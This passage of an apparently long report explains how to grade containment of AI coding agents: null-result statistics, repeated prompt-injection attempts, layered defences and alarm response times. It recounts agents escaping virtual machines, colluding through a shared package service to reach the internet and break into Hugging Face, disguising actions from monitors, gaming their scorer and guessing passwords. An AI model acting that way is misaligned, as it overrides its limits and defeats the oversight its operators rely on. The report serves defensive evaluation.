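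Most of this applies to the coding agent's monitor, which has to decide whether a command is harmful, but much less of it applies to the proxy. The string from the invented file either arrives outside or it doesn't, and the company knows which version of the proxy it tested. Finding the best attack is still difficult, but models have become much better at it since early 2025. So a null result for the proxy is easier to interpret than one for the monitor. When testing the monitor, the company should let the testers practice on a copy and have people, or at least a model unlike the one in the monitor, judge the results.

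### Failed routes, fixes and retests

The ECB requires testers to report the attack paths that failed along with those that succeeded. Without the failures, a grader who reads that nobody got past the proxy can't tell how many routes the testers tried. For each failed route, the record should include who or what made the attempt, how often, and why it failed. A route blocked by the proxy is evidence that the proxy works, but if the testers simply ran out of time, that is a reason to start the next test with that route.

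Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging every command automatically, with the time and the tool used. The log lets the company tell its testers apart from a real intruder who attacks during the same week.

After a test under the ECB's framework, the attackers and defenders review it together step by step, including what the attackers could have done with more time and resources. The bank then writes a plan that covers the cause of each weakness and its remedy. If the proxy let a request through because somebody had copied an old rule, deleting the rule fixes that one weakness, but a similar mistake will probably happen again unless the company changes how it writes rules.

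Administrators often want to fix a weakness immediately and have the testers check the fix the same day. This may be right for a critical weakness. But the testers are then attacking a different proxy, so the grader can't combine attempts made before the fix with those made after it.

Scarfone and colleagues say that testers must verify a fix by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test. This can show that the old attack no longer works, but a slightly different one still might, as UK AISI's researchers found when they hardened their sandbox. So after this repeat, the testers should get a new budget and a description of the fix, and try to get around it.

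### Three failures of a standard virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2026, describes an informal trial with several rounds of attacks and fixes. One of the firm's engineers asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox and read a file on the host. The model could do anything inside the machine.

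The engineer counts three escapes. The first is debatable, because the host crashed after about an hour and the model never read the file. The engineer had no doubt that it would have succeeded with more work. The engineer then installed all the operating system's available updates, but the model still got out, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that system. Finally, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, with only the features it needed. The model worked for about twelve hours, abandoned several approaches, and got out again, mostly through previously unknown flaws.

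Finally, the engineer tried a minimal virtual machine designed for security. The model crashed the host again but did not get out. The engineer thinks it might have escaped with more time.

The test involved one tester, one machine and one model, but that is enough to disprove the claim that a standard virtual machine will reliably contain a model of this ability for a day. It is harder to say how many other machines would have failed. The engineer's host ran an old version of Linux that gets fixes slowly. Faster updates might have stopped the second escape, and might even have stopped the third, which relied partly on a flaw already fixed in newer versions. The model also started outside the virtual machine, for convenience, so the engineer had to be able to check that it hadn't cheated.

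The trial provides much less evidence about the minimal machine, which held once, for an unstated time, against one model. The crash is also worrying because it means the model had found flaws in the host's kernel, although all of them already had fixes. If the company ran many agents on one host, a crash would stop them all.

Moving the coding agent from a container to a standard virtual machine would still be an improvement, but the grader shouldn't call the virtual machine a barrier against a model like GPT 5.6-Cyber. A minimal virtual machine that is updated promptly is a better candidate, and would need a much longer test. Trail of Bits also suggests limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time.

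### Reading a null result

Nobody got through in the trial of the minimal machine. This may be because the measure was strong, the attack was weak, or the attacker was unlucky, and statistics can help only with estimating the role of luck.

Suppose each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all n tries fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, we look for the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

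(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If every attempt to break the measure fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%.

| Tries, all failed | Bound from 3/n | Exact bound |
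|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not usable | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If we count the trial of the minimal machine as a single try, its result is consistent with a model that escapes 95% of the time.

The 1% bound means that if the true success rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. It is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because the coding agent would then succeed about 20 times in 2,000 sessions.

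If one try out of n succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tries. A single success disproves the claim that the agent will not get the code out, but the bound is still useful for the approval step and the monitor, which nobody expects to be perfect.

The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 300 copies of a model start from the same prompt and all try the same idea, they may all fail for the same reason, and the grader then learns little more than one attempt would have shown. Varying the prompts, tools and starting points helps make the attempts more independent.

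Sharing notes also means the sessions are no longer independent. The claim about the coding agent allows sharing, so a realistic test would too. But then all 2,000 sessions count as one long attempt, and the exact upper bound on the success rate after one failed attempt is 95%. The company could instead run separate sessions that share nothing, which would give a much lower bound, but for a weaker attacker than the one in the claim. It is probably best to do some of each. The separate sessions give a bound on how often a lone session succeeds, and the long attempt gives a list of the routes that a cooperating group tried.

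Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to attackers like those tested. For example, no amount of further testing with Claude Opus 4.6 would have predicted how often Mythos Preview succeeded in the Firefox experiment.

The runs must also be serious attempts to escape. Anthropic's 141,006 runs don't belong in the formula because Claude's task was to find a flag in an exercise, not to test the sandbox. Even a model told to escape may refuse or give up early, so someone should read a sample of the transcripts and leave out the runs in which it hardly tried.

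To check whether the attack was too weak, the company could add a flawed rule to a copy of the proxy, run the copy inside a second sandbox, and see whether the testers find the flaw. If they miss it, their failure to find others is very little evidence that the real proxy is secure. If they find it quickly, their failure to find flaws in the real proxy is stronger evidence, at least for flaws that are about as hard to find.

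### Signs of a weak test

Graders often have to rely on a report of a test that someone else ran. If the testers got through, the measure failed, however poor the test was. If they didn't, any of the following is a reason to give the result less weight:

- **No proof that the measure was on.** The report describes the configuration that the company intended, but nobody checked the one that was running.
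- **A weaker adversary than the claim describes.** The testers used last year's model, had two days instead of a month, or had to guess how the proxy worked.
- **The obvious route was off limits.** If the plan excluded the package site and the company built no copy of it, the test says nothing about the easiest way out.
- **Only standard attacks.** The testers ran an automated scanner or a published list of attacks and stopped when it finished.
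- **No failed routes.** The report says that the testers found nothing, but not where they looked.
- **The builders did the testing.** The Frontier Model Forum notes that internal teams know the system well but may have blind spots. If the people who wrote the proxy overlooked a flaw once, they may overlook it again.
- **The testers were still making progress.** If they had just found a way to crash the proxy when their time ran out, another week might have changed the result.
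- **The number of tries is missing or inflated.** A report might count every blocked request as a try, so that one session sending 10,000 requests looks like 10,000 independent attempts.

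## Counting repeated attempts and many agents

Test reports usually give the share of attempts that got past a measure. That figure is enough for an adversary who tries only once, but the claims about the coding agent cover 2,000 sessions, and a success in any one of them would disprove a claim. Even if a monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful commands, an agent that tried one such command in every session would probably get one through within the month.

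### From one attempt to many

Suppose, as for the rule of three, that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, or one in a thousand, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
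| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts produce one success on average, but 37% of adversaries would never get through and some would get through two or three times. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success in n attempts depends almost entirely on n × p. Cutting p to a tenth therefore protects the company only until the adversary makes ten times as many attempts, which an AI agent may be able to do by running more copies of itself.

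### Figures from prompt injection

Tests of prompt injection, the usual name for planting instructions in something an agent will read, provide useful public data on repeated attempts.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts at 0.1%. Rounding alone could explain why the reported rate is lower, since a rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.8%. A grader who wants to extrapolate should ask for the number of attempts and successes instead of a rounded percentage.

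Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because Claude models were scoring at or near the best possible result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark, and in September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on an expanded version. The table below compares these results with the formula. It also includes older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, from the technology news site VentureBeat.

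| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The tests differed too much to rank the models from this table. But in every row the measured figure is lower than the formula's. Rounding can't explain the large gaps for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Sol, though it can explain the gap for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's counts for that model add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives 1.0% for 15 attempts, which matches the measured figure.

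Five successes are very few to extrapolate from. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.16%, which gives a 2% to 15% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The test set-up also affects the result. Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added hundreds of attacks and Anthropic began testing with some of its production filters on.

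### How testers came to repeat their attacks

In January 2025, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* pointed out that many evaluations tried each attack only once, although a model may respond differently the next time. One such evaluation was AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. NIST staff used it to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to such attacks.

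In each test, the agent was doing an ordinary task when it came across planted text that told it to do something else. The five planted tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each planted task to 80% with 25 attempts at each.

NIST later worked with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several AI companies to analyze a public competition, described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt worked against every model. With that many attempts, even a model that rarely fails would probably be hijacked at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that fails only once in 10,000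 attempts would have an 85% chance of failing at least once. The number of successes against each model is more informative, and it differed sharply between models.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark builds on that competition, and Anthropic reports its results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. A US government request for information on securing AI agents also cites NIST's hijacking research (Federal Register, 2026).

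### Targets that vary in difficulty

The formula gives a much higher success rate than NIST measured. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, the chance of failing 25 times in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. The measured average was 80% because some of the planted tasks were much harder to get the agent to do than others.

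For a simpler case, imagine ten companies that each run one agent. Nine of the agents never follow a planted instruction, and the tenth follows one in every hundred. The average rate is 0.1%, the same as if all ten followed one in a thousand, but repeated attempts have a very different effect:

| Attempts on each agent | All ten agents at 0.1% | One agent at 1%, nine at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
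| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

The figures are the average share of agents that the attacker has beaten. After 100 attempts the two columns are still close, and the 5–6% for Opus 4.7 would fit a case like either one. By 1,000 attempts the columns are far apart, so a grader can't safely extrapolate from 100 attempts to the coding agent's 2,000 sessions.

One of these companies is almost certain to lose to a persistent attacker and the other nine are safe, so the 10% average also doesn't describe the risk that any of them faces. A company that relies on the average without testing its own agent doesn't know whether it is the vulnerable one.

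Real results vary in this way too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported two tests of Opus 5 in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the model was writing code and 0.54% when the model was using a graphical interface. The attacker beat 13 of the 40 coding scenarios but only 1 of the 14 graphical ones. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, it would have beaten about two-thirds of each set. The per-attempt rates alone would make the two kinds of work look equally risky.

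Attacks can differ in harm as well as difficulty. NIST found that getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and dangerous, while large-scale data theft was harder but would do far more damage than a harmless email. For the source code claim, a grader should therefore look for the success rate of attacks that send data out, rather than an average that includes harmless emails.

### Attempts that fail or succeed together

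The outcomes of repeated attempts can also share a cause. All 25 runs in Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee used the same instructions, so they were strong evidence about those instructions but much weaker evidence about how often a new set would work.

Shared causes matter especially when one attack reaches many agents. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1% for each inbox. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent obeys the email, and usually only one or two do. If the agents all run the same model and react identically, there is a 0.1% chance that all thousand obey. The average number of victims is one in both cases, but when the agents react identically, successful attacks are much rarer and do far more damage.

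NIST found that some families of attack in the competition worked across many models and scenarios, probably because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. So running half of the coding agent's sessions on a second, weaker model would probably let new attacks succeed without blocking many of the old ones.

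### Attackers who learn

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but an adaptive attacker's tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker to plant instructions for coding agents. When Anthropic ran it again in September, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

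Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers usually know the system less well, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices them.

NIST's earlier work suggests that attackers may not need such detailed knowledge. Its staff and UK AISI developed new attacks on a sample of tasks in one of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. These tests used a 2024 model, and newer models are more robust. But the claims about the coding agent assume that the adversary knows how its measures work, so the results for the better-trained attacker are more relevant.

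A success rate per attempt can mislead. When Anthropic added a filter that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, the new attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40.

### Agents that share what they find

Agents that pass findings to one another, as OpenAI's did, can do better than independent attempts, partly because they can avoid repeating failures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes out of the container and only one works. If each session tries one route at random, with no record of the others' attempts, the chance of finding the working route is 63% within 1,000 sessions and 86% within 2,000. If the sessions share a list of failed routes and skip those, they are certain to find it within 1,000.

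Sessions with a list can also share a successful route. On average, they would find it after about 500 sessions, and the remaining 1,500 could all use it. Without notes, only about two of the 2,000 sessions would get out. In this example, sharing would greatly increase the damage but have little effect on whether the claim fails.

### When another attempt gains nothing

The agent can't find a production password that was never in the container, no matter how many times it tries. A grader only needs to confirm that the password is absent, rather than run a test with thousands of attempts.

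That condition has to hold in every session, though. If developers paste a production password into one session in a thousand, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 sessions will contain one. The company should therefore scan for credentials whenever a session starts and whenever a developer adds something to it, rather than only checking the container once when it sets up the agent.

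Long random keys are almost as good. Even a million guesses a second for a year would have a negligible chance of finding a key with 128 random bits.

The proxy is a mixed case because a new idea might reveal a flaw in it, but repeating a blocked request would not. A grader should therefore count the distinct ideas tried against it. When grading developer approval and the monitor, the grader should count every request.

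### Attempt limits, lockouts and resets

How much a limit on attempts lowers n depends on what the limit covers. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1% of harmful commands and ends a session after blocking three. If the agent can then continue in a new session, 2,000 sessions allow about 6,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is 99.8%. If the limit is three attempts in the month across all sessions, the chance is 0.3%.

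False alarms may make the stricter limit unworkable. If the company's monitor blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and each session ran 100 commands, the monitor would block about 40 harmless commands a day, and the agent would be locked out almost immediately each month. The company would have to make the monitor more accurate or have a person review each block before counting it.

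A lockout that ends by itself is only friction unless p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is extremely small, as it is for a long random key. A limit of three attempts every 15 minutes still allows 8,640 attempts in a 30-day month, enough for a 99.98% chance of at least one success at p = 0.1%. A lockout that lasts until a person has investigated can be a barrier, provided that the person doesn't simply restart the agent.

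Limits tied to an account fail if the adversary can get more accounts. Anthropic includes account bans and rate limits, which it calls "friction", in a simulated social network where models run influence campaigns. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two such campaigns. The bans didn't stop either campaign, but the scores cover whole campaigns, so they don't show how much the bans slowed them.

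Limits are also useful when nobody intends harm. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5 began guessing passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. A lockout after a few wrong guesses would stop this, and losing the session would matter little to the company.

Resets leave the number of sessions unchanged but make each one start from the beginning. Suppose an attack takes three steps and a session has a 10% chance of completing each step it tries. If progress carries over, the agent needs fewer than 30 sessions on average. If every session starts in a fresh container, one session has to complete all three steps. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, so the agent needs 1,000 sessions on average. This is a large improvement, but the agent still has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 sessions. If the attack took five steps,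 that chance would fall to 2% over the same 2,000 sessions, and the reset would be much closer to a barrier.

A reset achieves this only if it removes everything the agent could use to carry progress forward. Anthropic warns that more and more of what an agent reads persists between sessions, including saved memories, instruction files and shared folders, and that an instruction planted in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. Even if the coding agent gets a new container every morning, it can continue an attack from the day before if it can leave notes in the code repository, which isn't reset.

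### The coding agent's month

If the coding agent makes one independent attempt in each of its 2,000 sessions, the risk over the month is:

| Chance of success per session | Chance of at least one success in the month |
|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2% |

If an agent makes ten attempts per session, n is ten times as large, so a 0.01% chance per attempt again gives a risk of 86%.

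The claims assume that the agent does everything it can to get past its restrictions. In ordinary use it would try much less often, though probably still sometimes. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's responses, generally to finish the user's task. If the coding agent behaved similarly and each session had 200 responses, a month of use would produce 400,000 responses and up to 40 such attempts. If every attempt needed approval and developers caught 99 in 100, the chance that at least one got through would be up to 33%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's employees use the model differently and not every attempt would send out source code.

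The grader can also work backward from the risk the company will accept. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 2,000 sessions, the chance per session must be below about 1 in 39,000. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 117,000 independent attempts without a success, which would cost about $2.3 million at $20 each. Few companies would pay that to test a monitor, and a new model or a better-trained attacker could make the result outdated. The source code claim therefore has to rest on a proxy that gives the same refusal however often the agent asks, rather than on the monitor or developers' approval.

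## Grading layers, alarms and response times together

The coding agent may have to get past the monitor, a developer and the proxy in a single attempt to send source code out. The simplest way to grade these measures together is to multiply their failure rates. If two layers each fail 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attempts, or once in 400. A third independent layer with the same failure rate would make it once in 8,000.

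These figures apply to a single attempt that has to beat every layer at once. Over 2,000 attempts, a 0.25% chance of success per attempt becomes a 99% chance of at least one success. An agent that keeps its progress after beating a layer can beat the layers one at a time, which takes an average of about 40 attempts instead of 400.

Multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, and they often don't.

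### When one cause defeats two layers

Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause can undo the effect of redundancy. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because one flood could stop all of a reactor's backup pumps.

The easiest way to estimate the damage is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of each layer's failures that come from the shared cause. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs.

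Suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause. That cause then occurs 1% of the time and defeats both layers. Each layer also fails 4% of the time for reasons of its own, and two such failures coincide 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. Together the layers fail about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often as simple multiplication suggests. (PTC's version leaves out the coincidences and would give 1%.)

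| Layers, each failing 5% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

A third layer with the same weakness is hardly worth adding. Halving the risk from the shared cause would do more, bringing the figure for two layers down to 0.7%.

A grader will rarely have data on beta for a sandbox and a monitor. Without it, the chance that both layers fail could, under the model, be anywhere from 0.25%, if they share no causes of failure, to 5%, if they always fail together. Using 5% seems safest until somebody has looked for shared causes.

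### Shared causes in AI deployments

To look for them, the grader can take each pair of layers and ask what single event would defeat both. Common answers are:

- one kernel, if the monitor runs on the same machine as the container it watches
- one proxy or package service that both blocks the internet and keeps sessions apart
- one credential that every session uses
- one model family that acts as both agent and monitor
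- one on-call engineer who receives every alarm.

The kernel is often the easiest of these to deal with. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* gives the container specialist's view that "Containers don't contain" because kernels have flaws. If the program that asks developers for approval runs on the same host as the container, an agent that takes over the host can switch that program off. Running the program on another machine easily prevents this.

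Using one model family for both jobs is harder to fix. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a model that tends to miss a kind of flaw when writing code will also tend to miss it when reviewing or testing code. People also make overlapping mistakes. Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

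Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which different models' programs also tended to fail the same tests. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Other work the paper cites found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself.

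Most of this evidence comes from programming tasks, so it can't establish the value of beta for a monitor that reads shell commands. It does suggest pairing a model with a safeguard that isn't a model. The proxy's fixed list of allowed destinations has flaws, but a persuasive comment in a script can't change it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, similarly advises nuclear sites to use layers that take different tactics to defeat.

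### Delay counts only after detection

In its guidance on the physical protection of nuclear sites, the IAEA assumes that "all barriers can eventually be defeated". In the terms used for grading containment, every wall is therefore friction. A site is secure when it combines the delay from its walls with detection and response.

Delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. Suppose a fence takes an hour to cut. If it has no sensor, the intruder can spend that hour cutting it without the guards knowing. If a sensor goes off at the first cut, the guards have an hour to get there. The response succeeds only if it arrives before the remaining delay runs out.

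An alarm counts as a detection only after somebody has assessed it and confirmed that it is real, according to *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)*, a 2013 training module from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The module also teaches that a long wait before this assessment lowers the chance of detection. Responding takes more time. In a separate guide to evaluating protection systems, the IAEA counts the time to assess the alarm, tell the commander, send out the responders and travel to the right place. With an AI agent nobody has to travel, but somebody still has to find a person with the authority to stop the work, end every session and cancel the agent's credentials.

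The IAEA calls an alarm timely if the adversary would still need longer to finish than the response needs to arrive. If there are K timely alarms, and alarm i detects the adversary with probability Pᵢ, the chance of interrupting the adversary is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_K)

The formula excludes alarms that come too late, however reliable they are. Its result then has to be multiplied by the chance that the response works once it arrives.

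### A case in hours

Suppose the coding agent could reach the customer database in 20 hours (all figures here are invented). It needs 8 hours to get out of the container, 10 more to find the production network and a credential that works there, and 2 more after logging in to reach the first customer record.

There are three alarms along the way. One looks for odd commands in the container and has a 50% chance of catching the agent at hour 1. Another looks for unfamiliar programs on the host and has a 60% chance at hour 8. The last looks for logins to production from unfamiliar machines and has a 90% chance at hour 18. If the alarms are independent and the response always works, the outcome depends on how fast the company responds:

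| Response time | Timely alarms | Chance of stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Hours 1, 8 and 18 | 98% |
| 4 hours | Hours 1 and 8 | 80% |
| 15 hours | Hour 1 | 50% |
| 63 hours | None | 0% |

With a response time of 4 hours, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. The best of the three alarms adds nothing, because it leaves only 2 hours to respond. A response takes 15 hours if an alarm goes off at six in the evening and somebody reads it at nine the next morning, and 63 hours if it goes off at six on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until nine on Monday.

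Now suppose the company delays every login from an unfamiliar machine by three hours. Any patient adversary can wait that long, so the delay is pure friction. But the company now has 5 hours to respond after the last alarm instead of 2, which is enough for a 4-hour response, and the chance of stopping the agent rises from 80% to 98%. The same delay at the start of the session would not raise that chance, because no alarm could have gone off yet.

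Friction can therefore deserve a good grade, as long as it comes after a reliable alarm and delays the agent for longer than the response takes. It can't help on a route that takes seconds. For example, if the package site accepts uploads, the agent could send out a source file before anyone had read the alarm, so the company needs a barrier there.

The IAEA does this calculation for every credible path to the target and grades the site by the worst one. It also checks how many layers offer timely detection. With a 15-hour response, only one of the three alarms in this example leaves enough time to respond, so the company has no defense in depth.

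### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no internet access. Their one permitted network path was a proxy on OpenAI's own network that supplied software packages, and they eventually got through it.

This service was a shared cause of two failures. The sandboxes depended on it to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, and it did neither. Many sessions used the same login, according to OpenAI's technical report, and the service was not designed to stop its users from seeing one another's activity. Agents began leaving messages for each other there in May.

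On July 9, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped that attempt, but the agent then got around them by going through the package service.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

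The agents cooperated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone. They often succeeded because some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own task but gave the others information. The figures for agents and messages are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

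OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents | Nothing |
| June 27 | An alarm went off, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigated an outage and found that agents had taken over the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
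| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Didn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Didn't notice |
| July 19 | An alarm went off at 12:03 | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

By the nuclear rule, the sandboxes delayed the agents for more than long enough. The first agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11, about six weeks after the internal team's sighting and two weeks after the June alarm. Even a company that took several days to respond could have acted in time. The June alarm is the most instructive failure because detection worked. Responders understood that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, but the run continued.

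OpenAI's July 5 response didn't work. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and removed the shared login, but the agents were back on the internet within about two days. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents at the time. Stopping a single run in May or June might not have prevented the break-in, since other runs used the same service. Stopping all of them until somebody understood the problem very probably would have.

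By July 19 the containment layers were delaying the agents much less. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alarm, far faster than before. But within three hours of the alarm, agents had read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. About an hour later they had broken out of a container onto the host machine.

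OpenAI's plan of action addresses both problems. Risky workloads now get two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff who receive an urgent alert can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, a one-hour response would have come well before the break-in. But OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, and the 30-minute limits are goals, so a grader should want to see them met in a drill.

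### Monitors as alarms

Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. A grader can't infer from this rate what share of whole attacks the classifier would stop.

The monitor has several chances to catch an attack that takes several steps. If it missed each step independently with probability 0.17, it would catch at least one of three steps 1 − 0.17³ = 99.5% of the time. But if it always misses one kind of action, it will miss every step of an attack that uses only that kind.

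A monitor can deserve a poor grade as a block but a good one as an alarm. If it only blocks commands, an agent with a 17% chance of getting each command through needs about six tries on average. If somebody stops every session and investigates after the first catch, the agent has to succeed on its first try.

Someone has to read the alarms, though. At auto mode's error rate, about 40 a day would be false. If each takes 15 minutes to assess, that is ten hours a day. In a month of 800 false alarms, there may be one real attack or none. Staff will fall behind or stop looking carefully, which lengthens the response time even though the monitor hasn't changed. Sandia National Laboratories therefore treats the nuisance alarm rate as one measure of how well detection works.

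A catch rate also needs a confidence level. The IAEA gives the example of a sensor that must detect at least 85% of intrusions, with 95% confidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a sensor with no misses would need 19 tests to show this.

Isolation can keep the people who are supposed to respond from seeing what is happening. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, shut out companies' security software, which could detect only a single opaque program. Anthropic provides logs instead, but if they arrive every six hours, they can add up to six hours to the response time. Moving the coding agent from a container to a virtual machine would have the same drawback. The company could partly compensate by monitoring the boundary, since every command enters from outside and every network request leaves through the proxy, but it still wouldn't see what a script does while running.

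The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised their actions in parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. A grader can settle this for the coding agent by having a tester run a harmless command, try to disguise it, and then check what reached the monitor.

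### Strong models or badly built sandboxes?

Security specialists disagree about what the incident shows. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with the right software around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. On this view, people were surprised only because they had overestimated OpenAI's sandboxes. Alderson, a software developer, also considers the sandboxing lax.

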